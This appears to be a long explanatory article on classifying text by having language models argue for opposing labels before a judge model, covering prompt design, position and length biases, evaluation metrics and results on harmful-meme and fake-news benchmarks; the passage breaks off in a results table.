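# Language models as judges between two opposing rationales: prompts, biases and accuracy in classification

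## Classifying by comparing an argument for each label

Text classification means giving each piece of text one label from a fixed list. For example, a moderator may want to know whether a post breaks a rule, and a fact-checker whether a claim is true or false. A large language model, a program that writes text in reply to a written instruction (the prompt), can be given the text and asked directly for its label. Alternatively, one model can write an argument for one label, a second can write an argument for the opposite label, and a third can read both and choose the label with the better argument.

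Suppose a gardening forum bans advertising, and a member posts: "My tomatoes stopped splitting once I bought the Greenleaf drip kit. Thirty dollars, and they ship anywhere." The first model must explain why this post breaks the rule. It writes that the post names a brand, quotes a price and mentions delivery, none of which a reader needs in order to learn about watering tomatoes. The second model must explain why the post doesn't break the rule. It writes that a grower is reporting a personal result, that the post has no link or discount code, and that nothing suggests the member earns money from a sale. The third model reads the post and both arguments and judges the second argument better, so the forum's software records "not advertising".

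The post here is the item, meaning the thing to classify. Each short argument for a label is a rationale, the models that write the rationales are debaters, and the model or person that reads both and picks a label is the judge. The procedure then has three steps:

1. Each debater writes a rationale for the label it has, whether or not that label is true.
2. The judge compares the rationales.
3. The system reads off the label that belongs to the winning side.

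The third step is mechanical because the designer has already fixed which side stands for which label. The first two steps leave the designer more choices. The debaters may each write once without seeing the other's text, or reply to each other over several turns. One model can play both debaters and the judge under different prompts.

To test whether the arguments help, researchers usually compare the results with a direct baseline, in which the same judge labels the item without seeing any rationale. Another comparison is consultancy, in which the judge sees the argument for only one side.

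The idea of a judge between two opposed AI debaters comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed training two agents to argue in turns before a human judge, each trying to win. The proposal rests on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues regarded whether this holds in any particular setting as an empirical question.

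### Why people use it

A model asked directly for a label can miss what a text implies. *Towards Explainable Harmful Meme Detection through Multimodal Debate between Large Language Models* (Lin, Luo and colleagues, 2024) discusses a meme that likens Jesus to a scarecrow and reports that a model tends to call it a playful comparison and overlook the religious background. A model that has to defend the label "harmful" must look for that background. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to posts whose picture and caption are harmless separately but hateful together. It uses a "prosecutor" model that presumes guilt and a "defender" model that presumes innocence. A model told to find malice may find it in a harmless post, which is one reason to include a defender.

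The three steps don't guarantee that the better argument supports the true label. In *Explainable Fake News Detection With Large Language Model*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) gather sentences from news reports that support each label, have a language model write one justification for "true" and one for "false", and pass both to a small trained classifier. They openly assume that the language model will produce solid reasoning for the correct label and weak, inaccurate reasoning for the other, so that the difference in quality reveals the correct label. Much of the case for the procedure depends on this assumption. If a model argues about equally well for either label, the judge must rely on what it already knows about the item or, worse, on surface cues such as length, tone or jargon, which can sway a judge without bearing on the truth. It also matters whether the debaters have evidence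 that the judge cannot see.

The other attraction is the explanation. A member whose post disappears will want a reason, and the winning rationale is a ready-made one; both Lin and colleagues and Wang and colleagues have their systems output it for that purpose. An early forerunner shows what it takes for such a text to count as the real reason. Kumar and Talukdar (2020), in *NILE*, worked on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their system writes an explanation for each of the three labels and then chooses among them. They objected to the two simpler designs:

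- A system that picks a label first and explains it afterwards may offer reasons that had no part in the choice.
- A system that writes a single explanation and then derives the label from it has, in effect, settled on the label already, because otherwise it would not know what to explain.

When every label has an explanation, a researcher can alter the explanations and see whether the verdict changes. Kumar and Talukdar also saw that a system could pass this check without using the content of the explanations. Their judge read the original sentences too, so it could tell from an explanation's wording which label it supported and work out the answer from the sentences alone. To counter this, they added training examples that contrasted the right explanation with explanations of the same form from other items.

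Most classifiers of this type come without such a check, so the winning rationale supports the verdict but may not be why the judge reached it. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a plausible rationale shows an ability to write rationales but is no evidence of what drove a decision. People, too, can give convincing reasons even for choices whose outcomes an experimenter has secretly altered. Debate has one advantage over an explanation written after the fact, because the judge has read the rationale when it decides. But a debater wrote that rationale before the verdict, so it was not written to explain the judge's decision.

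### Two other methods with similar names

Much of the research on "LLM judges" concerns preference rating, in which a model picks the better of two chatbot answers to a user's question. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) made the approach well known. Its judge could also declare a tie, and was scored on how often it agreed with human preferences. GPT-4, then a leading model, agreed with people over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

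A prompt for comparing two chatbot answers looks much like one for comparing two rationales, but the tasks differ. Both chatbot answers are meant to help the user, whereas one of two opposing rationales always supports a false label. A judge may reasonably prefer the better-written chatbot answer, but a judge that prefers the better-written rationale will make mistakes, because that rationale may support the wrong label. Findings about judges of chatbot answers therefore carry over best when they concern how a model compares any two texts, such as the effect of their order.

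Group discussion is the other related method. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had copies of a model, usually three, answer a question separately, then read one another's answers and revise their own, usually over two rounds. The copies had no assigned sides, and there was no judge. On arithmetic problems, the method raised a 2023 model's accuracy from 67% to about 82%, while a majority vote among copies that had not seen one another's answers reached 69%. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) describes the now-standard version, which ends the discussion with a majority vote.

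In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), roughly 94–99% of groups of debating models that began divided were unanimous by the twelfth round, compared with about 36% when the models reflected without debating. The debating groups mostly settled on the answer that already had a majority, including when that answer was wrong. Two debaters with fixed and opposite sides cannot converge like this, so the risk of error shifts to the judge, which decides alone.

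The shared name makes the literature hard to search. In *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) reviewed 141 studies and found no widely accepted definition of "multi-agent debate". Of the three definitions they quote, one has the agents arrive at a common answer, one does not require consensus, and one has a judge manage the exchange and obtain the solution. The group decided in 52.3% of the 151 designs in those studies, and a judge decided in 39.1%. Their own criteria require actual discussion, with a chance to put opposing arguments over multiple rounds. The simplest version of the three steps, with one rationale per side and no replies, would hardly count as a debate under those criteria.

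### Measuring whether the labels are right

The plainest measure of a classifier is accuracy, the share of items that get the correct label. It can mislead badly when one label is much commoner than the other. Suppose the gardening forum has 1,000 posts, of which 100 are advertisements, and compare two classifiers. One labels every post "not advertising" without reading it. The other is a judge that reads two rationales per post, catches 70 of the 100 advertisements and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 ordinary posts. (All of these figures are invented.)

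| | Always "not advertising" | Judge with two rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements caught (true positives, TP) | 0 | 70 |
| Advertisements missed (false negatives, FN) | 100 | 30 |
| Ordinary posts flagged (false positives, FP) | 0 | 90 |
| Ordinary posts passed (true negatives, TN) | 900 | 810 |
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Precision, "advertising" | undefined | 0.44 |
| Recall, "advertising" | 0.00 | 0.70 |
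| F1, "advertising" | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| F1, "not advertising" | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.47 | 0.73 |

By accuracy, the classifier that never reads anything wins. The other measures show why nobody should want it:

- Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are advertisements, TP / (TP + FP). For the judge this is 70 / 160.
- Recall is the share of advertisements that the classifier catches, TP / (TP + FN), or 70 / 100.
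- F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean, which works out to 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). It is high only if both precision and recall are high.
- Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of the classes. The rare class counts as much as the common one, so always guessing the common one brings little reward.

Whether a debate helped can depend on whether accuracy or macro-F1 is used to measure it. When Lin and colleagues tested ChatGPT on memes about COVID-19, adding the two rationales lowered its accuracy from 70.1% to 68.1% but raised its macro-F1 from 64.1% to 65.8%.

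Macro-F1 also has a weakness. It changes with the mix of classes even when the judge's error rates stay the same, as Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Balanced Accuracy*. If the judge in the table classified 500 advertisements and 500 ordinary posts with the same error rates as before, its macro-F1 would rise from 0.73 to 0.80. Macro-F1 scores from datasets with different class mixes are therefore not directly comparable. Collot and colleagues prefer balanced accuracy, the average of the recall for each class, which is 0.80 for this judge on either mix and 0.50 for the classifier that never flags anything.

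The choice of metric can reverse a ranking. In one case, with 83 violations among 1,000 examples, one judge caught 76% of the violations with 133 false alarms, and another caught 57% with 69 false alarms. The second judge had higher accuracy and macro-F1, but the first had higher balanced accuracy. Which judge is better depends on how harmful a missed violation is compared with a false alarm, which no formula can determine.

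Collot and colleagues add that accuracy is suitable for preference rating, because head-to-head comparisons produce balanced labels. This reasoning does not apply to opposed rationales, because each of the two texts the judge compares argues for a fixed label, and one label can be much more common than the other. On the forum, "not advertising" is the correct label nine times out of ten.

### Accuracy, bias and repeatability

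A judge can also have faults that these scores don't reveal. A bias is a consistent tendency to favor one verdict for reasons unrelated to the item. The judge may favor a rationale because of its place in the prompt (position bias), because of the name of its side, such as "B" or "Con" (label-name bias), or because its side spoke last in a debate of several turns (the last-speaker effect). A swap test checks for position bias by having the judge compare the same pair in both orders, and the flip rate is the share of pairs whose verdict changes with the order. Repeatability is whether the judge returns the same verdict when it sees exactly the same prompt twice. Some judges also state their confidence, and their calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often they are right.

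A judge can have one of these properties without the others. A judge that always picks the first rationale is perfectly repeatable but has the most position bias possible, and it will be right about half the time if the order is random. Choosing by coin toss removes the position bias, but it is not repeatable and is no more accurate.

Real models show milder versions of this problem. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models in March and April 2026 as judges of paired answers, with the models' built-in reasoning switched off. They measured accuracy with Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, which is what the classifier that never flags an advertisement would score. The small model Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge they measured, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1. But it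 chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge, and its kappa was only 0.289 on JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs with objectively correct labels.

A judge with little position bias can still be inaccurate. GPT-5.4-mini deviated from an even split between positions by just over one percentage point, compared with 12.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it was clearly less accurate on JudgeBench, with a kappa of 0.372 against 0.578. The models were comparing answers rather than opposing rationales, so these figures may not transfer, but position bias and accuracy should still be separate properties when judging rationales.

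Very high accuracy limits how biased or noisy a judge can be. If a judge choosing between two labels is right on 95% of items in each of two runs, the runs can disagree on at most 10% of items, because one run must be wrong wherever they disagree. The same limit applies to the flip rate when the two runs differ only in the order of the rationales. At 80% accuracy the limit is 40%, so a judge with a respectable score can still be very biased or noisy.

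## How the debaters and the judge are prompted

The order of the options, the names of the sides or the wording of the question can make a prompt favor one label before either debater has made a point. Lin and colleagues published the full prompts for their meme debate, which makes it a good example to examine.

### A meme debate, phrase by phrase

Lin and colleagues ran the debate on two models from 2023. LLaVA, an open model that accepts images, received the meme itself. The version of ChatGPT they used could read only text, so LLaVA described the picture for it. Each debater wrote once, without seeing the other side's text, and the same model then acted as judge.

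Each LLaVA debater receives a prompt containing the words printed on the meme and one of the two labels. The prompt is for "a streamlined explanation" of "how the harmfulness of the meme is reasoned as" that label, using the picture, the words and background knowledge. The two debaters' prompts differ only in the label.

Lin and colleagues present the label to each debater as settled, to draw out background knowledge that a direct question can miss. But the debater with the false label gets the same instruction, and nothing in it discourages making up facts. A judge that doesn't know a religious or historical reference cannot tell it from a made-up one. Both prompts also include the phrase "the harmfulness of the meme", so even the debater arguing for "harmless" gets wording that suggests harm.

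A model prompted to argue for a given label may argue for the opposite one, and a designer would miss this without reading the rationales. One meme in the error analysis shows a boy with cotton candy and the words "you mean i don't have to pick it?!?", a joke that depends on linking the boy's race with cotton picking. When LLaVA was told to explain why the meme was harmful, it instead called the meme "a harmless, fun, and comical representation". Both rationales therefore argued that the meme was harmless, and the system wrongly chose that label.

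For ChatGPT, Lin and colleagues added the phrase "without explicitly indicating the label" to both the request and the system message, the standing instructions that come before a request. They wanted readers to be able to infer the label from the reasoning. The instruction could also help a judge. A rationale that opens with "this meme is harmful because" states the verdict before giving any reason, and a judge may treat that confident statement as evidence. In this design, though, the instruction can't hide much, because the judge's prompt prints the label in front of each rationale.

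That prompt shows the judge the meme, then "(1) Harmless:" followed by one rationale and "(2) Harmful:" followed by the other. It ends with the question "is this meme harmless or harmful?" Several features of this short text could affect the verdict:

- "Harmless" comes first in the numbering, in the order of the rationales and in the question. If the judge favors whatever comes first, it favors "harmless" on every meme. Lin and colleagues report that reversing the rationales made little difference.
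- Each rationale carries its real label, so the judge may respond to the word "harmful" as well as to the argument under it.
- The question is about the meme and does not mention the rationales. A judge can answer it from its own impression and ignore both arguments. Lin and colleagues read the answer as a preference for one rationale, but the prompt never asks for such a preference.

ChatGPT's judge also received a system message, which first calls it "a harmful meme detector". This role may make the judge readier to flag a meme, since a detector is meant to find something. The message then describes a competition between two debaters, with the rule that "there must be a winner and a loser in a debate". This rules out a tie, even for a meme on which reasonable people disagree. It could also encourage the judge to reward the better debating performance, although the next words instruct it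 to decide whether the meme is harmful by evaluating the explanations.

The rest of the message could influence the verdict in other directions. Lin and colleagues point out that a picture and a caption can be harmful together when neither is harmful alone, and add only "and vice versa" for the opposite case. They also forbid the judge to rely on its imagination or to let "exaggerated or misinterpreted explanations" affect it. That warning suits a procedure in which one side always argues for a false label, but the judge still has to work out which explanation is exaggerated. Lin and colleagues did not test these phrases separately, so the effect of each on the verdicts is unknown.

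### Giving each side its evidence

A debater discussing a meme can argue from what it learned in training. A debater discussing this morning's news cannot, so the fake-news system of Wang and colleagues finds evidence first:

1. The system takes news reports related to the claim and splits them into sentences.
2. A small trained model scores how strongly each sentence supports "true" and how strongly it supports "false", and weights both scores by the sentence's relevance to the claim.
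3. The system ranks the sentences once for each label and keeps the top ten for each.

For each rationale, the language model then receives only the ten sentences for the label it has to defend.

One claim in the tests blamed Barack Obama's administration for the shortage of protective masks early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The sentences supporting "true" included a Trump administration official's complaint about mismanagement after the 2009 swine flu. The sentences supporting "false" accused Donald Trump of shifting the blame. The system answered "half", in agreement with the fact-checking site Snopes.

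Splitting the reports into two camps prevents the side with more reports from winning on numbers alone. Wang and colleagues introduced the split because earlier systems tended to follow the majority of reports. The split also has two drawbacks. A debater isn't given the evidence against its side, so it cannot respond to it. The trained classifier that picks the label receives the claim and the rationales but not the reports, so it cannot check the rationales against the reports.

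The rationale prompt makes checking even harder. It includes a warning that the sentences "are mixed with noise", and the system message allows the model to go beyond them and does not require it to identify the ones it used. This could undermine the method's assumption that the false label gets the weaker rationale, because a model that finds no support in the reports can write something plausible instead.

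*A Graph-Enhanced Defense Framework for Explainable Fake News Detection with LLM* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of the system that no longer splits the evidence between the two sides. A language model first breaks the claim into smaller claims. For a rumor that discharged nuclear wastewater would make salt unsafe, one of these was that the sea is the only source of salt. The system then finds the five report sentences closest in meaning to each smaller claim and gives the same five to both sides. The two rationales therefore differ only in how the debater interprets the evidence, and neither side depends on a sorting model to select its evidence.

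Under the 2026 rationale prompt, the debater may not name the label or repeat the claim. The researchers also tried a simpler prompt without this ban to check whether such wording mattered. GPT-4 generally rated the rationale for the correct label as more informative and sounder under both prompts, so the gap in quality does not depend on the ban. This comparison does not show whether the ban changes verdicts.

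### Choosing the judge and what it sees

Lin and colleagues used one model for all three roles so that no difference between models could affect the result, which also makes the comparison with a direct baseline cleaner. The disadvantage is that the judge shares the debaters' blind spots. For example, if LLaVA misses the significance of cotton as a debater, it will probably miss it as a judge.

A model may also prefer text that resembles its own. Lin and colleagues switched to GPT-4 to score the quality of their explanations because they wanted to avoid this bias, but it may still have affected the scores. GPT-4 gave ChatGPT's explanations 4.82 out of 5 for persuasiveness and LLaVA's 4.03, whereas human annotators, on a smaller sample, gave them 3.76 and 3.75. Lin and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 favored ChatGPT's explanations because the two OpenAI models are related. In a debate, this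 bias matters most when different models argue for the two labels. If one model writes both rationales, a preference for its style favors neither side.

A designer can train a small model as the judge on labelled examples instead of prompting a general one. Both research groups did this for their final systems and got much better labels than from a prompted judge. A trained judge learns a particular dataset's rule for assigning labels, but it needs hundreds or thousands of labelled items and may be less accurate when the rule changes.

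The judge may or may not see the item being classified. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026), two models accuse different suspects in a detective story that the judge has not read, so their first speeches have to set out the facts. Hiding the story is useful in oversight research, which tests whether a judge can learn the truth from better-informed debaters. In a moderation system, there is no reason to hide a short post from the judge, and a judge that can read the post can check whether the debaters quote it correctly.

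In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) gave both debaters reference sources on COVID-19 and had them cite what they used. Citations help a judge most if the judge can open the sources. When sources are long, showing the judge only the cited passages is a reasonable compromise, although a debater can still choose a passage that misleads out of context.

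A judge that sees the item can reach a verdict without the arguments, as in the meme prompt. Rahman and colleagues had their human judges record a verdict before the debate, which shows how many answers the debate changed. With a model, it is better to collect that first verdict in a separate call, because a model that has just written "not advertising" may stick to that answer when it is given the arguments.

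### One speech or several

When each side gives a single speech, the debate needs only two model calls before the judge's. Neither side speaks last, and neither can tailor its case to the other's. But a false statement in one rationale goes unanswered unless the other side anticipated it. The original argument for debate relied on lies being easy to refute, and one-turn designs omit the refutation. Lin and colleagues list the single turn as a limitation and suggest that several turns could recover details the debaters missed.

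Without rules for rebuttals, debaters may repeat themselves. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran public policy debates with an opening, a rebuttal and a final speech. In the rebuttal, debaters had to quote the opponent's exact claim before answering it, so that they could not ignore or distort it. In the detective debates, rebuttals could reinterpret existing evidence but not introduce new evidence, which stops the last speaker from raising something that nobody can answer. Rahman and colleagues let the judge question either debater in each of three rounds, which helps if the judge can identify what information it lacks.

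A designer who wants several speeches must also decide whether the sides speak at the same time or in turn. Prasad and Nguyen had both debaters write each speech without seeing the other's speech from that round, so neither gained from going first. Each side therefore had to wait a round to rebut the other, and neither could reply to the other's final speech.

In a sequential debate, each speaker can answer what came just before, but one side has to speak last. If the side arguing for the same label always speaks last, any effect of speaking last becomes a bias toward that label. The detective debates therefore had the side accusing the real culprit speak first in two stories and second in the other two. A classifier can do the same by randomizing the speaking order for each item.

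### Order, names and length

A fixed order is simple and makes results easy to reproduce. It suits a trained judge, which can learn that the first slot always holds the case for one label. Lin and colleagues also use the order to pass on information. Their full system puts the rationale that the prompted judge preferred first in the input to the small trained judge, and shuffling the rationales would remove this information.

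For a prompted judge, presenting the rationales in random order is safer because it stops position bias from always helping the same label. The bias still causes errors, but they fall on both labels. Running a swap test on every pair also detects verdicts that change with the order, but it doubles the number of judge calls.

The names of the sides also need care. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (Liu, Liu and He, 2024) uses a judge prompt with blank slots for the names, filled with A and B, P and C, 1 and -1, or Pro and Con. Label names such as "harmful" and "harmless" make it hard for the judge to confuse the sides, but the judge may react to the words themselves. Neutral names avoid this, but the software has to track which label each name stands for.

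No pair of names for the rationales is completely neutral. For example, A comes before B, and 1 is greater than -1. If the first rationale is always named A, a preference for A looks the same as a preference for the first position. The designer can separate the two by randomizing each rationale's name and position independently, which gives four versions of each prompt.

Giving the debaters neutral names makes it more useful to ban them from naming the label they defend, because the judge's prompt no longer supplies it. The judge can still usually tell from an argument which side it supports. A designer can also tell the judge to ignore any labels the debaters give themselves. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), a judge has to decide what a long answer finally concludes, and its prompt includes the instruction "IGNORE inline self-labels".

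Debaters are given length limits because a longer text can look better without containing better reasons. The detective study used verbosity as one of its four rhetorical tactics, citing evidence that both people and models tend to favor longer answers. Models also differ in how much they write. ChatGPT's explanations of harmful memes were on average about 44% longer than LLaVA's. In 2024, Wang and colleagues limited both sides to 200 words.

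A shared maximum still allows one side to write 60 words and the other 200. A narrow range, such as 80 to 120 words, makes the rationales closer in length, and software can reject any that fall outside it. However, a debater with little evidence may naturally write less, and a minimum makes it pad a weak case until it looks as full as a strong one. If padding is the greater worry, a low maximum with no minimum is better.

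The designer can also tell the judge to be fair. The judge prompt in *TrustJudge* (2025), written for comparing two chatbot answers, warns the judge not to be swayed by the answers' order or length or by the assistants' names. Such a warning is easy to add, but unlike random ordering and length limits, it works only if the judge can follow it.

### How the judge gives its verdict

The 2024 debate prompt of Liu, Liu and He has the judge name the winner "without any other words". Short answers take little compute and are easy for software to read. The *TrustJudge* prompt instead has the judge briefly compare the two texts before giving its verdict. A language model writes one piece of text at a time, and each piece can influence the next, so reasoning can change the verdict only if the model writes it before the verdict. The summary in the 2026 fake-news system cannot change the predicted label,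 because the model that writes the summary has already received that label.

Many current models reason internally before they answer. Asking them for only a verdict shortens the visible reply but does not necessarily prevent reasoning. It also gives the designer less to inspect when the verdict looks wrong.

Prasad and Nguyen set five criteria for judging their debates: whether the sides answered each other directly, the quality of their evidence, the logic, the arguments left unanswered, and the relative importance of the consequences. These criteria make sense for deciding who won a policy debate, but only some of them suit classification. An unanswered argument may still be wrong, and the consequences of a post do not determine whether it is an advertisement. A classifier's judge should concentrate on evidence and logic and pick the label they support, even if the other side debated better.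 The question put to the judge should also be direct, because GPT-3.5, one of the judges tested by Liu, Liu and He, did worse than chance when asked to name the loser instead of the winner.

A forced choice gives every item a label, which keeps the software simple and prevents the judge from avoiding hard cases. It also hides the cases that the rule doesn't settle, because the judge picks one interpretation without flagging the ambiguity. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that a policy can define "harmful content" clearly and still leave many cases where nobody can say whether something is harmful enough to remove.

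If the prompt allows a third answer, it has to define it. The *TrustJudge* prompt offers a tie but does not explain when to declare one. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, a judge compares an answer with two descriptions of the world, without knowing which is true, and may label the answer "ambiguous", which the prompt defines as being vague, containing substantial elements of both descriptions, or contradicting key facts. The "half" label in the fake-news systems instead means that the claim itself is partly true. For a moderator, "unclear" is most useful if it means that a person should look at the post. Anyone measuring accuracy must then decide how to count those posts, because a judge can look very accurate by declining to classify every difficult one.

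Finally, software can obtain the verdict from the judge's written answer or from the probabilities behind it. Models read and write text in short pieces called tokens, and before writing each one they assign a probability to every possible token. Suppose the next token should be the name of the winning side, A or B, with probabilities *p*(A) and *p*(B). The judge's preference for A is then

*p*(A) / (*p*(A) + *p*(B)).

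If *p*(A) is 0.56 and *p*(B) is 0.24, with the rest spread over other tokens, the preference for A is 0.70. A written answer would most likely just be "A". With the number, a forum that particularly dislikes missing advertisements can flag posts at 0.40 instead of 0.50. It can also combine two orders. If the preference for "advertising" is 0.70 in one order and 0.44 in the other, the written verdicts would probably conflict, but the average is 0.57, a weak verdict for "advertising". (These figures are invented.)

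The trained classifiers in both fake-news systems also give each label a probability and choose the highest. This is harder with a prompted judge. Some model providers do not reveal token probabilities. If the judge reasons before answering, the probability of the final token mostly reflects a conclusion it has already written down, so it is often close to 0 or 1. Token probabilities may also be a poor measure of accuracy. Prasad and Nguyen cite earlier research in which they were fairly well calibrated after a model's initial training but became less so after further training on human feedback.

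### A sample prompt

The following prompts are for the gardening forum. Each side gives one speech, under a neutral name and within a narrow length range. The judge sees the post and the rule, reasons before reaching a verdict, and writes its answer, which can be "unclear". The software fills in the parts in braces. For each post, it picks the names and the order of the speeches at random, runs the judge, then runs it again with the order reversed. If the verdicts differ, or either is "unclear", the post goes to a moderator.

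The debater's prompt:

> Here are a forum rule and a post. Make the best honest case that the post {breaks / does not break} the rule.
>
> Rule: {rule}
>
> Post: {post}
>
> Use only the rule and the post. Quote the words you rely on, and do not invent facts about the member or the product. Give reasons without announcing a verdict. Write 80 to 120 words.

The judge's prompt:

> Decide whether a post breaks a forum rule. Two writers have each argued an assigned side, so a well-written argument may be wrong. The writers' names and the order of their arguments are random.
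>
> Rule: {rule}
>
> Post: {post}
>
> Argument {K or R}: {first argument}
>
> Argument {R or K}: {second argument}
>
> Check each argument against the post and ignore anything the post does not support. Give no credit for length, tone or confidence. In at most 100 words, explain which remaining reasons settle the question under the rule. On the last line, write K or R for the side whose conclusion is correct, or UNCLEAR if the rule does not cover the case or the post leaves out a fact you would need.

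## What classification benchmarks show

Reading a rationale for each label has raised the scores of some prompted judges by several points and lowered the scores of others. Training a judge on labelled examples has made a much larger difference. All the prompted judges in the studies below are models from 2023 and 2024 that have since been replaced, so their scores may not predict how a current model would do.

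### Harmful memes

Lin and colleagues tested their meme debate on three public collections. Harm-C contains memes about COVID-19, Harm-P contains memes about US politics, and FHM comes from a Facebook contest on detecting hateful memes. Lin and colleagues merged the upper two of the three harm grades in Harm-C and Harm-P, so that every meme was labelled either harmful or harmless.

The table gives accuracy and then macro-F1, in percent, with each model's direct baseline for comparison.

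| Judge | Harm-C | Harm-P | FHM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, direct | 50.3 / 49.7 | 49.8 / 34.9 | 51.2 / 46.5 |
| LLaVA, two rationales | 58.2 / 56.2 | 56.1 / 52.6 | 57.0 / 56.6 |
| ChatGPT, direct | 70.1 / 64.1 | 59.9 / 58.0 | 56.2 / 55.5 |
| ChatGPT, two rationales | 68.1 / 65.8 | 62.1 / 61.7 | 62.0 / 61.6 |
| Small trained judge, LLaVA's rationales | 87.0 / 86.4 | 90.7 / 90.7 | 75.6 / 75.4 |
| Small trained judge, ChatGPT's rationales | 86.2 / 85.2 | 90.0 / 90.0 | 76.6 / 76.4 |

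The rationales raised LLaVA's accuracy by about six to eight points on every collection, but from a very low starting point. On Harm-P, LLaVA's direct answers reached 50% accuracy and a macro-F1 of only 35%. Giving every meme the same label would produce a macro-F1 of about 33% on an evenly split collection, so LLaVA must have given nearly all the memes the same label. With the rationales, it used both labels.

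LLaVA's result on Harm-C looks worse beside the simplest possible classifier. The test set has 124 harmful and 230 harmless memes, so a program that always answers "harmless" has an accuracy of

230 / (124 + 230) = 65.0%.

The LLaVA judge scored 58.2% after reading both rationales, which is 24 fewer correct answers than the program. ChatGPT as judge got only 11 more right than the program. The program's macro-F1 is just 39%, and both judges beat that comfortably. Their verdicts therefore contained some information about the memes, but anyone who cared only about accuracy would have done better to ignore LLaVA's. The other two test sets are close to evenly split, so a constant answer scores about 50% on them. (The exact figure for Harm-P is uncertain, because the prompted judges' percentages fit a test set of about 319 memes and the paper lists 355.)

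The rationales raised ChatGPT's accuracy by almost six points on FHM and two on Harm-P, but lowered it by two on Harm-C. The drop on Harm-C amounts to seven of 354 memes. It could be due to chance, since a score near 68% on that many memes has a 95% margin of error of about five points.

The two measures together reveal a larger change in ChatGPT's behavior on Harm-C. Only one split of right and wrong answers comes close to fitting each pair of scores:

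| ChatGPT on Harm-C | Direct | Two rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful memes caught, of 124 | about 52 | about 75 |
| Harmless memes flagged, of 230 | about 34 | about 64 |

With a debate, ChatGPT flagged memes as harmful much more often. Its balanced accuracy rose by less than three points, from about 64% to 66%, so the main effect was that it missed fewer harmful memes but wrongly flagged more harmless ones. One plausible cause is that every meme now came with an argument that it was harmful. A moderator might welcome this trade-off, but lowering the threshold for flagging might have achieved much of it without a debate.

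These comparisons also don't show that the opposition between the rationales helped. With the direct prompt, the model labels the meme straight away, while the judge in the debate first reads two paragraphs about it. A single neutral explanation might have helped as much, but Lin and colleagues did not test a prompted judge that reads one.

### What the rationales add to a trained judge

The small judge in the last two rows of the first table is a version of Flan-T5, a language model far smaller than LLaVA. Lin and colleagues trained it on about 3,000 labelled memes for each of Harm-C and Harm-P, and 8,500 for FHM. They then ran an ablation, removing parts of the system one at a time. In every version below, the judge receives the meme itself, and LLaVA writes any rationales. The scores are accuracy in percent.

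| What the trained judge reads besides the meme | Harm-C | Harm-P | FHM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.3 | 88.2 | 73.6 |
| Only the rationale for "harmful" | 82.2 | 89.1 | 70.6 |
| Only the rationale for "harmless" | 85.3 | 88.8 | 72.6 |
| Both, in a fixed order | 85.6 | 88.4 | 71.4 |
| Only the one that the LLaVA judge preferred | 85.6 | 89.4 | 73.4 |
| Both, with the preferred one first | 87.0 | 90.7 | 75.6 |

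Training accounts for most of the improvement. Without rationales, the trained judge beat the LLaVA judge that was given both rationales by 25 points on Harm-C, 32 on Harm-P and 17 on FHM. Giving the trained judge both rationales in a fixed order added 2.3 points on Harm-C and almost nothing on Harm-P, and lost 2.2 on FHM. Putting LLaVA's preferred rationale first added 1.4 points on Harm-C, 2.3 on Harm-P and 4.2 on FHM. In total, the rationales and LLaVA's preference between them added between two and four points on each dataset.

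The gain of 4.2 points on FHM is surprising, because LLaVA's verdicts there were right only 57% of the time. Lin and colleagues suggest that the order directs the small judge's attention to training examples that LLaVA got wrong. Much of the gain could also be noise. When they changed only the size of the small judge, accuracy on FHM ranged from 71.4% to 75.8%, and on Harm-C the smallest version did best, at 88.4%, so differences of two or three points in this table are weak evidence.

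The debate raised the system's scores above those of earlier meme detectors, the best of which scored 85.0% on Harm-C, 89.8% on Harm-P and 75.0% on FHM. Without rationales, the trained judge scored below all three figures, while the full system exceeded each by two points or less. The choice of debater made little difference. Final scores with ChatGPT's and LLaVA's rationales were within about a point of each other, even though ChatGPT was far better than LLaVA at labelling Harm-C directly.

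Results from systems with more parts are harder to interpret. *MV-Debate* (Lu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) uses four analysts to examine a post for surface cues, hidden meaning, contradictions between picture and text, and social context. A judge scores their answers, the best-scoring analysts may revise theirs, and a separate model gives the final label. No analyst has to defend an assigned label. If the system scored better than a single model, the improvement could come from any of its parts, so it would not show whether a judge benefits from reading a case for each side.

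### Fake news

Both fake-news systems use a trained model as the final judge, but in each study the researchers also tried replacing it with a prompted GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. They used two collections of claims, RAWFC and LIAR-RAW. RAWFC has 200 test claims from Snopes, split almost evenly between "false", "half" and "true". LIAR-RAW has 1,251 test claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, with six labels from "pants-fire" to "true". The scores below are macro-F1, in percent.

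| Judge | What it reads besides the claim | RAWFC | LIAR-RAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, prompted | Nothing (direct baseline) | 44.4 | 25.1 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | All the news reports | 39.3 | 21.9 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | Two rationales (2024 system) | 29.7 | not tested |
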